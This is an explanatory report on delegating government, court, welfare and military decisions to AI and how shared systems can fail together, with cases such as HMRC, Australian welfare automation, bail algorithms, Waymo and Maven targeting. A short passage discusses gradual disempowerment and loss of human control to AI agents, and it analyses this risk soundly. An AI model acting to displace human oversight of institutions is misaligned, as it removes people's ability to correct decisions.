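# AI decision-making in governments and armed forces, and the risk of systemic failure by 2050

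## What it means to delegate a decision, and what makes a failure systemic

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help make decisions that officials, officers and managers used to make by themselves, such as whether a household keeps a benefit, whether a bank lends, and which targets a military staff puts before its commander. Delegation means letting an AI system make such a decision, or shape it so strongly that the person who signs it rarely changes it. A systemic failure is one that stops a whole system, such as a welfare service, a market or a chain of command, from doing its job. Delegation can remove many of the everyday errors that people make, but it can also make many decisions go wrong at once, and people who study the subject disagree about which effect will matter more by 2050.

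Stopping a benefit payment is a routine government decision. In the UK, the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to around 6.9 million families. A parent who moves abroad usually loses the right to it, and many never tell HMRC that they have left. In 2024 HMRC began looking for these parents in airline passenger data from the Home Office, the interior ministry. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what happened next. HMRC used plain data matching, not AI, but people and software shared the work in the same way as they would with more capable software.

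### Four levels of delegation

At the lowest level of delegation, the AI informs an official, who makes the decision. For example, software compares travel records with benefit claims and shows an officer that a claimant seems to have been abroad for more than twelve weeks. The officer looks for other evidence and decides. HMRC's pilot worked much like this. Staff knew that the travel data recorded intended journeys, including cancelled trips, so experienced officers checked the payroll tax system for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK. That check alone removed 12% of the matches before any payments stopped.

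At the next level up, the AI recommends an action. The officer opens the file, finds a proposal to suspend the payment, perhaps with reasons, and accepts or rejects it. Software that analyses information and recommends an action is called a decision-support system. This arrangement has a human in the loop, because a person must approve each decision before it takes effect.

At the next level the AI acts unless a person objects. For example, the software sets a date for stopping a payment, and the payment stops then unless someone steps in. A decision can therefore go through because an officer is on leave or a letter went to an old address. It also matters whether the person who can object is an official or the claimant. When HMRC relaunched its checks in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended any payments. HMRC's staff ran that process, but software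 could run it with the same letter and deadline, and the claimant would then be the only human check left.

At the highest level the AI acts alone. Australia reached this level by mistake, with a conventional computer system rather than AI, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Australian jobseekers who repeatedly miss compulsory tasks, such as appointments, can lose their income support. The law used to say that the responsible official "must" impose this penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may", so that somebody had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response, but nobody changed the software. Officials still judged the excuse and recorded the failure, and the system cancelled the payment as soon as they did. It cancelled the payments of 964 people before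 the employment department, DEWR, paused such cancellations in July 2024. The government has since promised money for safeguards and compensation, according to DEWR's notice *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

A person took part in each of those Australian cases, but one step too early. Each step of a process therefore has its own level of delegation, and a process that involves many people may still include a step that no person takes.

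Other writers divide the scale slightly differently. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also has four levels, and it places automated lending one level below full autonomy as long as people can override the outcome afterwards. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) treats automation as a spectrum and gives the example of an overcrowded hospital, where a model may bar a patient from emergency care, or a nurse may review its output before anyone acts. Overriding a decision afterwards is a weaker safeguard in the hospital than in lending, because a bank can reopen a loan application but a patient denied emergency care may be harmed before anyone reverses the decision.

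### Who signs, and whose judgement settles the outcome

The levels describe an arrangement on paper, and practice can differ greatly from it. HMRC ran a first full rollout from August to October 2025, between its pilot and its relaunch. It told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making and that staff made every suspension by hand. But the experienced staff it had counted on were not available. It brought in temporary workers, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved that check to the end of the process. HMRC also noticed only after the rollout had begun that the Home Office match now covered the previous five years instead of the previous twelve months.

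HMRC suspended 23,794 payments, and 59% of those claimants turned out to be eligible. That figure may overstate the error rate, because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and some who did so may not have qualified. A better measure is the 5,327 payments, more than a fifth of the total, that were automatically restored when HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check. An officer had signed for each of those suspensions, but the decisions were based on the travel record because the officer had little else to go on.

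Aghion and Tirole (1997) studied the same gap between bosses and subordinates in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever holds the information, and overload and urgency are among the things that shift it. HMRC's temporary staff faced both, with as many as 5,240 new enquiries in a single week of October.

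A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers keep the sign-off, according to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to managers. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) separates the delegation of an inference from the delegation of a choice. In the benefit office, the inference is "this person has left the country" and the choice is "stop the money". An office may keep the choice for its staff and delegate the inference to software, but if the rule is that people who have left lose the benefit, the inference largely determines the choice. People also tend to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call automation bias.

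According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a person's approval is meaningful only if they can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. The paper concerns research teams, but the test suits a benefit office just as well. HMRC's temporary staff could in principle decline to suspend a payment, but they could not make the check most likely to give them a reason to do so.

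Courts and regulators have also started to look beyond who formally signs a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the European Union's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused credit after a German credit agency, SCHUFA, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which EU law forbids unless one of a few exceptions applies. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

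British law applies a similar test but is more permissive. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, defines a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved in it. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator describes the new British rules as a move from prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. The person affected by a decision therefore has to do more of the work of objecting to it.

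### Language models, agents and the model behind many offices

Much of the present push to delegate comes from large language models, a kind of AI that can answer questions and write in ordinary language. To train one, a computer runs large amounts of text through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well what comes next. Further training makes it follow instructions. The result is a file of numbers, and every copy is identical. A benefit office could give such a model a claimant's letter and bank statements, ask whether they show residence in the UK, and get a one-paragraph answer.

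An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little supervision. Most current agents have a language model at their core. An agent told to find claimants who have moved abroad might search travel records, look up payroll data, write to a claimant, read the reply and change the payment record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly distinguishes a basic chatbot, which produces a single output for each query, from an agent, which carries out many steps faster than its user can meaningfully review them. An agent can also operate at several levels of delegation at once. For example, it may ask permission before stopping a payment but decide which records to read without asking.

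Training a leading model is very expensive and running one more copy is cheap, so a few companies train models and many organisations rent them. A benefits ministry, a hospital and a bank may each buy different-looking software from a different contractor, while all three contractors send their questions to the same model. The three buyers may not know that they share it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a single model underpinning hundreds of applications. When the developer updates such a model, the behaviour of all the applications may change. They will not behave identically, because each adds its own instructions and records, and researchers have to measure how much those differences vary the mistakes.

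### From one error to a systemic failure

"Systemic" has two meanings in this field, and writers do not always say which they mean. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) notes that the EU's AI Act uses the word for large-scale harm to society from the most capable models, whereas in finance it usually means the collapse of a whole system through linked failures. The financial sense is the useful one here because it distinguishes a bad error from the breakdown of a whole system. HMRC's first rollout was a bad error. It affected roughly one in 290 families on child benefit, some of whom described hardship, but the service kept paying the rest. HMRC changed course within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. In a later letter to Parliament, it said it had backdated payments to people who proved eligible, and that the checks were now a controlled, routine part of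 its work.

An error can grow into a breakdown by three routes.

Correlated failure means that many decision-makers make errors at the same time because those errors share a cause. Suppose that thirty regional benefit offices each have their own officers and software, but all rely on the same flight records. A family flies out of Belfast, comes home through Dublin and drives back across the land border, so the records show a departure and no return. Every office would make the same mistake about every such family in the same month, though no office had influenced another. HMRC's data had this gap, and around 800 of the claimants in the first rollout lived in Northern Ireland. When officers each misjudge a few cases for different reasons, the errors are scattered and an appeals team can keep up with them. It may not keep up with a correlated failure, and asking a neighbouring office for a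 second opinion would not help, because that office uses the same records.

A cascade is a failure that spreads because one part's error sets off errors in others. When HMRC wrongly suspended child benefit claims, the errors led to telephone calls. The National Audit Office counted 74 calls in the first week of September 2025 and 3,205 in the last week of October, by which time HMRC had to stop opening new enquiries so that its staff could deal with the old ones. The spread ended there. It would have gone further if, say, a housing office had treated a suspended claim as proof that the family had left and stopped their rent support, and a bank had then treated the missed rent as a sign of bad credit. Both would have acted sensibly on the information they received. Speed also matters, because linked software may not leave the time to ask questions that people have when they pass files from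 desk to desk.

A single point of failure is one component whose error or capture can bring down or redirect the whole system. Suppose every benefit office must query one national eligibility model before it pays anyone. If the model fails, nobody gets paid, even if the officers are good at their jobs. If an intruder or a corrupt insider gains control of the model, that person decides where the money goes. The Australian compliance system was a mild case, in which one piece of outdated logic applied to every jobseeker who reached the last penalty. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that consultants who reviewed the system in 2025 could give no assurance about the decisions it was producing.

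The routes can combine, and the obvious way to block one may leave another open. A government that fears dependence on a single model can buy from several suppliers, but if those suppliers trained their models on similar data, the models may still fail together. Hacker and colleagues therefore list single-model and multi-model risks separately.

### Five views and four questions

Advocates of delegation argue that people make so many avoidable errors that handing decisions to well-tested machines will prevent more harm than it causes. Critics of algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm or very similar ones for all decisions of a given kind, answer that shared systems turn scattered errors into simultaneous ones. Those who warn of gradual disempowerment expect people to lose influence over their institutions as machines replace them in many small steps, each reasonable at the time.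 *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose some of it to AI far below superhuman ability. Others fear that AI in military command could speed up a crisis and misread it, making accidental war more likely. Sceptics of these predictions expect human judgement to stay in charge, because institutions adopt technology slowly and have good reasons to keep people responsible for important decisions.

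These camps could agree on every definition above and still disagree, because they expect different answers to four questions. How far will delegation have gone by 2050? The sceptics' case depends on this more than the other camps' cases do. Do AI systems from different makers make the same mistakes? If they do, buying from several suppliers protects a government much less than it seems to. Do human overseers catch the errors that reach them, or do they sign as HMRC's temporary staff did? And can an institution contain a failure, as HMRC did within weeks, when the decisions come faster and cannot be backdated?

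## The case for delegation: fewer human errors

Advocates of delegation point first to the errors people make when they rely only on their own judgement. According to the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan, different judges in American criminal courts treat the same type of defendant very differently, and one judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Judges also make predictable mistakes, such as releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. Judges can make these errors without acting in bad faith. Someone deciding a fortieth case late in the afternoon may be tired or in a bad mood, and rarely finds out how a colleague would have decided the same case.

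Software does not get tired, and a scoring formula gives the same score for the same inputs whoever is on duty. Auditors can also test a formula in ways they cannot test an officer, by running it on ten thousand old files or by changing the claimant's sex in every file and seeing which scores change. If they find a fault, one correction can reach every office on the same day, while retraining thousands of officers takes years and works only partly. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says that AI can help detect improper transactions, and it lists inaction among the risks that governments should manage. On this view, a government that keeps a less accurate human process because it feels safer is choosing to accept more errors.

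One correction to software can fix an error in every later case, but somebody has to make it. Australia's benefit software consistently applied an outdated penalty rule for two years because nobody corrected it. Language models can also be inconsistent because they usually generate text partly at random, so the same file can get two different answers unless the office turns the randomness off.

In April 2026, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. Its stated reasons have more to do with speed and cost than with human error. According to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years*, the country's leaders want quicker decisions, more responsive services, higher productivity and lower operating costs.

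### Bias and noise

Errors of judgement come in two kinds, bias and noise, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein explain for a wide audience in *Noise* (2021). Bias is consistent error in one direction, while noise is variation between people who judge the same case, or between one person's judgements of it on different days.

Suppose that a benefit office has overpaid a family by £100, and three officers separately work out the debt from the same file. They arrive at £90, £110 and £130. Their average is £110, so the office has a bias of £10 against the family. The noise is the spread of the three answers around that average. Statisticians usually measure the total error by squaring each officer's mistake and taking the mean. The mistakes here are −10, +10 and +30, their squares are 100, 100 and 900, and the mean is about 367. That total divides exactly into the two kinds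 of error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise² = 100 + 267

If a program that always answers £110 replaced the officers, it would keep all of their bias, but the total error would fall from 367 to 100. Advocates rely heavily on this arithmetic because it means a machine trained on biased human decisions can still be more accurate than the people it learned from. The remaining bias is also easier to find and remove. An auditor who sees £110 every time can subtract £10, whereas in an ordinary office each officer handles different families and nobody sees the pattern.

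The example assumes that the officers knew only what was in the file. In practice, an officer who departs from the average may have noticed something the file leaves out, in which case the departure is useful information. Experiments are needed to tell whether real disagreement between officials is mostly noise or mostly information, and researchers have studied this most closely in bail hearings.

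### Bail decisions

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City to predict the risk each defendant would pose if released. They had to work around a gap in the records, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done at home.

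Their solution relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, since their later behaviour was on record, and had the algorithm jail the riskiest first until it had jailed as large a share as a strict judge would. Then they compared the remaining crime with the crime under the strict judge. The strict judges had drawn their extra detainees from across the risk ranking rather than starting at the top. In one simulation of a full policy, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, and it could do so while reducing racial disparities.

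No court had delegated a decision to that algorithm, and the study became the standard citation for delegation on the basis of simulations. In later work, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined judges who saw an algorithm's bail recommendations and could override them. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. That is close to what advocates of delegation would predict if discretion were mostly noise. But the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so banning overrides would also lose some good judgement.

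A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is less favourable to the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from 1,891 first-arrest cases. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on the defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history. A fixed formula turns the score into a recommendation to demand cash bail or release the person without a deposit. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation in each case. Seeing it made no measurable difference to how often the judge was wrong. A wrong decision meant demanding bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime, or releasing someone who then did.

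The researchers also calculated that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did, without clearly catching more of the people who went on to offend. They tried a very wide range of weights for the two kinds of mistake and found none at which the score was clearly better than the judge. Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

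The Wisconsin and New York results can both be right. The New York algorithm learned from a large set of local cases, and the researchers set it to jail defendants at the same rate as real judges. The Wisconsin formula used a short list of facts and recommended bail too readily. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still make bad decisions if its owners choose the wrong threshold for bail. Any claim that algorithms beat judges should therefore specify the algorithm, the threshold and the group of judges.

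### Child protection and breast screening

Outside the courts, recent trials are more encouraging, though most test AI that advises people rather than replaces them. In an American county, teams of about six social workers meet each morning to decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. They have minutes for each family and can visit only about 30% of them. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial covering 4,681 children in which the teams could consult a risk score for some families but not others. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 29% among children whose teams could see the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

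The teams' meeting notes suggest that the score contributed to this result by saving them from searching through a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. The teams did not get the result by obeying the score, since they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills also estimated how well the algorithm could have done alone at best, and found that the teams with the score did at least as well, though the estimate is imprecise.

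Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found a similar benefit in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Over 14 months and 4,752 referrals, the score led to more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Reports are a weaker measure than hospital records, because someone has to notice the harm and call. Neither trial included a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so neither shows what would happen if a county removed the social workers.

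A Swedish breast-screening trial went further and delegated a real, if narrow, decision to software. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the trial by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), software decided whether a scan needed one reader or two, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or the usual one and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and may have been missed by the earlier scan. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, HealthDay (2026) reports, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The researchers set out to show that the new arrangement was no worse, and they did. A gap of eleven cancers is too small to prove that it was better, but doing as well with fewer second readings is a benefit where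 radiologists are scarce.

### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis offer the clearest test of replacing humans entirely, because nobody sits at the wheel and there are police records of human crashes on the same roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026) compared human drivers with cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, in four cities from 2021 to 2024. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund.

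Driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the two sets of crashes comparable, the researchers read the companies' reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These were about 22% of the crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive, or 68% fewer. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

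The gap varied by city. IIHS's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the cars crashed 4% more often, but Collision Repair Mag notes that they had driven only about 555,000 miles there, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. The study left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet carry passengers without a driver.

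Waymo's own figures cover more driving. By June 2026 its cars had gone 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the company estimates average drivers would have had on the same kinds of street. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, about 3 compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. A company's account of its own safety deserves some suspicion, but Waymo uses crash reports that the regulator publishes, and the IIHS study found a difference in the same direction.

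Some of the drop in injuries occurs because robotaxis travel empty on their way to customers, with no passengers to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found nobody aboard in about half of driverless crashes. It found that 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars, but the figure was 44% when the driverless car had people in it. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap in severity. They explain much less of the reduction in how often cars crash.

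The evidence also comes from a single operator, Waymo. Of the 159 crashes that the IIHS researchers judged worth reporting to the police, 70 involved Cruise, Zoox and other companies. Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for those companies because they do not publish their mileage, and a company with a good safety record has more reason to publish its mileage. Waymo's cars also drive only on city roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Within those limits, the result is strong, and it is the best evidence that advocates have.

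### Military targeting

Armed forces make a similar argument, based mainly on the limits of human attention. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded footage around the clock that nobody had time to watch, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Maven Smart System, American military software built largely by Palantir, scans such feeds, marks possible targets for analysts and sends strike requests up the chain of command. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* presents the automation as a cure for the "fatigue-driven errors" that come with tedious work.

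People also make fatal mistakes when a machine has the right answer. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This is a strong example for advocates of delegation, though a single case cannot show how often crews are right to overrule their systems.

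Advocates most often quote a number from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The brief reports that a cell of roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven software, matched the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The brief is about how the army developed the software, and it does not define "performance" or give an error rate for either cell. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, while the 20 people were in exercises that ended with live rounds fired at practice targets.

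The figure has less support than its repetition suggests, because CSIS, Kahn and colleagues, and a later CSET report all take it from Probasco. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has claimed a much smaller saving for a different task. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing *The Economist*, he said Maven let a staff one-tenth the usual size plan a campaign as large as the Iraq war. His claim rests on a classified study.

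Public evidence on precision is thinner, and much of it is old. A week after Maven's first combat trials began in 2017, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine. According to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, although during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. In later tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has improved since, but its defenders mostly cite its speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the war with Iran, said in March 2026 that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

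Faster targeting can be less accurate. Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A cell of 20 people would then have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. Maven could still reduce mistakes overall by detecting an ambulance that a tired analyst would have missed, but nobody has published a comparison of wrongful strikes with and without it.

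### What an error rate leaves out

The Waymo, bail and breast-screening figures are all averages (crashes per million miles, mistakes per defendant, missed cancers per thousand women), so they do not show whether errors happen one at a time or all at once. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta after its robotaxis failed to cope with floods. Human drivers on the same flooded roads would have made different choices, some of them fatal, but they would not all have stopped for the same reason. A crash rate does not distinguish scattered failures from simultaneous ones, and it may leave out a suspended service entirely if the cars stop safely.

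Suppose a benefits service makes 100,000 decisions a month and its appeals team can correct 5,000. Its officers get 3% of cases wrong, so the team can correct all 3,000 errors each month. The service then buys software that makes no mistakes for 59 months. In the sixtieth month, a faulty update causes it to get 60,000 cases wrong. Over the five years, the software's error rate is 1%, a third of the officers' rate, and any study that counts errors per decision would rank it well ahead. But the appeals team would need a year to correct that one month's mistakes.

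## The case that shared systems fail together

Critics of algorithmic monoculture can accept that software makes fewer errors than officials and still object to giving every office the same software. They draw on a statistical fact familiar to insurers, that the chance of a disaster depends on how often errors happen together. The average number of errors doesn't show this, because it depends only on how often each office is wrong.

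### How correlation changes the arithmetic

Suppose N offices each decide one case, and each is wrong with probability p. The expected number of errors is Np, whether the offices have nothing in common or all run the same program. For a hundred offices that are each wrong 5% of the time, that is 5 errors.

The variance, which is the average squared distance from that expected number, does depend on what the offices share. Score each office 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. One office's score has a variance of p(1−p), and if the offices err independently, their variances add up to Np(1−p). If they do not, every pair of offices adds something more. The correlation r measures how far two offices err together. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong at the same time. Each office forms a pair with N−1 others, which makes N(N−1) pairs if each is counted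 from both sides, and each adds r × p(1−p). So

variance = Np(1−p) + N(N−1) × r × p(1−p) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

The term in square brackets grows quickly. With a hundred offices, a correlation of 0.01 almost doubles the variance, though it is far too small for anyone to notice by comparing two offices. A correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 10.9.

Adding offices does not solve the problem. If the correlation between offices' errors is 0.1, the share of offices that are wrong has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points around its 5% average, even with a million offices. With independent errors, that share would get closer to 5% as the number of offices grew.

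Researchers can look for this effect without knowing its cause. *Picking on the Same Person: Does Algorithmic Monoculture lead to Outcome Homogenization?* (2022) compares how often several systems fail the same person with how often that would happen by chance. Two offices that each err 5% of the time would both be wrong in 0.25% of cases if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.1 between their errors would nearly triple that, to about 0.73%.

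A hundred offices could each rely on an independent official who errs 5% of the time, or they could all share one system that errs 1% of the time. In this example, every office must answer the same new question each day, such as whether a certain kind of residence permit entitles its holder to a benefit. The officials average 5 errors a day and make more than ten on about one day in a hundred. The chance that all hundred are wrong on the same day is 0.05 to the hundredth power, a number with 130 zeros after the decimal point.

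The shared system makes an average of 1 error a day, a fifth as many as the officials. But it makes no errors on 99 days out of 100, and 100 errors on the other day. Its variance is 99, compared with 4.75 for the officials.

Real offices fall between these extremes. Officials read the same manuals and attend the same training courses, so their errors are never wholly independent. Offices that share a model give it different files, so it will not always fail in all of them at once. Buying different models reduces the correlation between offices' errors less than one might hope, because tests have found that rival models make some of the same mistakes.

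### When a hundred errors are worse than a hundred times one

The shared system is still five times better if a hundred simultaneous errors do exactly a hundred times the harm of one, because then only the average number of errors matters. This is probably true of wrong parking fines. A hundred drivers who each receive one on the same day are no worse off than if the fines had arrived over a month.

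The shared system is worse only if harm grows faster than the number of simultaneous errors. If one isolated error does harm h, the officials cause about 5h of harm a day, assuming that their few daily errors do not interact. The shared system causes harm on only one day in a hundred, so the officials are the better choice only if that day's harm exceeds 500h. A hundred isolated errors would do 100h of harm, so the simultaneous failure has to be more than five times as bad as the same errors spread out.

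The factor of five is the ratio of the two error rates, 5% to 1%. If the shared system erred only 0.1% of the time, the simultaneous failure would have to be fifty times as bad. Advocates of delegation can therefore answer critics by making the system more accurate, and critics need to explain why simultaneous failure would do so much more harm.

The most common reason is the loss of a fallback. When one hospital's admissions system fails, ambulances can go to the next hospital, but not if every hospital in the region has the same fault. An appeals team is another fallback, and a burst of errors can overwhelm it, as the faulty update did in the earlier benefits example. If the team here could correct 20 errors a day, it would keep up with the officials' errors, but every hundredth day the shared system would leave 80 people without a remedy.

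Second opinions are another fallback that offices may try to automate, by having one AI agent check another's work. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. They also warn that such agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. A manager who sees that three agents approved a payment may then trust it more than one check would justify.

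Panic also makes harm grow faster. If one bank's software wrongly marks a healthy industry as risky, firms in that industry borrow from another bank. If every bank's software does so at once, the firms have to sell what they own to raise cash, prices fall, and loans to other firms start to look risky too. Hacker and colleagues take this pattern from the study of bank runs, and one of their criteria for systemic risk is that the collective harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms. Another is that some of the harm may be irreversible.

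The most extreme case is the decision to retaliate against a missile attack. If one radar crew mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, the crew at the next station can contradict it. But if all the stations run the same software and make the same mistake, the commander gets no conflicting report and has perhaps ten minutes to decide. The harm has no fixed relation to the number of stations that were wrong, because it depends on what the commander and the other side do next, and a strike cannot be undone if the error is discovered later.

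Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of errors. A hundred identical mistakes are easier to notice than a hundred different ones, and one correction can fix them all. How much this helps depends on how soon somebody notices the mistakes.

### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

The argument so far depends on something unusual going wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even in ordinary conditions, and even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

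In their basic model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it, so each relies on a ranking that contains some errors. A firm can use its own recruiter, who ranks candidates independently of the other firm, or a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

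If a firm's rival uses a recruiter, the algorithm is the better tool for the firm, since it is more accurate and still independent of the rival's list. If the rival uses the algorithm and hires first, the choice is harder. The firm can use the algorithm too and hire the algorithm's second choice, or use its own recruiter and get a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates.

Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a committee with two posts to fill. It ranks all the candidates and hires the top one. It can then hire the second on the list, or meet again the next day, rank the remaining candidates again and hire the new favourite. Under the conditions of their theorem, meeting again is better on average. For the same reason, if the algorithm is only as accurate as the recruiter, a firm that hires after a rival has used the algorithm prefers the recruiter. If the algorithm is far more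 accurate, both firms prefer it. At some accuracy in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either.

At exactly that accuracy, the combined value of the two hires is:

- if both firms use the algorithm: what a recruiter finds when hiring first, plus what a recruiter finds when hiring second after a rival with the algorithm
- if both firms use recruiters: what a recruiter finds when hiring first, plus what a recruiter finds when hiring second after a rival with a recruiter

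Recruiters appear in the first line because, at this accuracy, a firm does just as well by switching to a recruiter. The two totals differ only in who picked before the second firm. A rival with a less accurate ranking more often leaves the best candidate behind, so the second total is larger. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it whatever its rival does, but both would still do better if neither had it.

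Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic planning, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because every driver has a good reason to use it. Like the drivers, nobody in the hiring model makes a mistake. They add that the loss may be hard to notice because no crisis draws attention to it.

The proven loss from sharing an algorithm is often small. In one case with three candidates and a common pattern of ranking errors, sharing reduced the total value by about 4%. In a simulation with three firms and four candidates, each firm got a hire worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss also occurs only when the algorithm's accuracy is within a limited range. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, sharing it is best for everyone. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under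 another, with fifteen candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) put a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. They proved that, for any number of firms and algorithms, when every firm chooses in its own interest, the firms together still get at least half of the best achievable total.

Their proof takes each hire in the best arrangement and checks whether, with the firms' actual choices, an earlier firm would already have taken that candidate. If the candidates already taken account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the firms have hired at least half of that value between them. Otherwise, more than half of the value lies in candidates who are still available, and each firm could expect to get at least its share of that value by switching to the tool it would use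 in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, together they must already be getting at least that much.

The loss can come very close to half. For example, a huge pool might contain only two good candidates, who are almost equally good. One algorithm always ranks the better one first and everyone else at random. Another puts both good candidates near the top, in random order. If every firm uses the first algorithm, one firm hires the better candidate and the others almost certainly miss the second. Even so, no firm would gain by switching alone.

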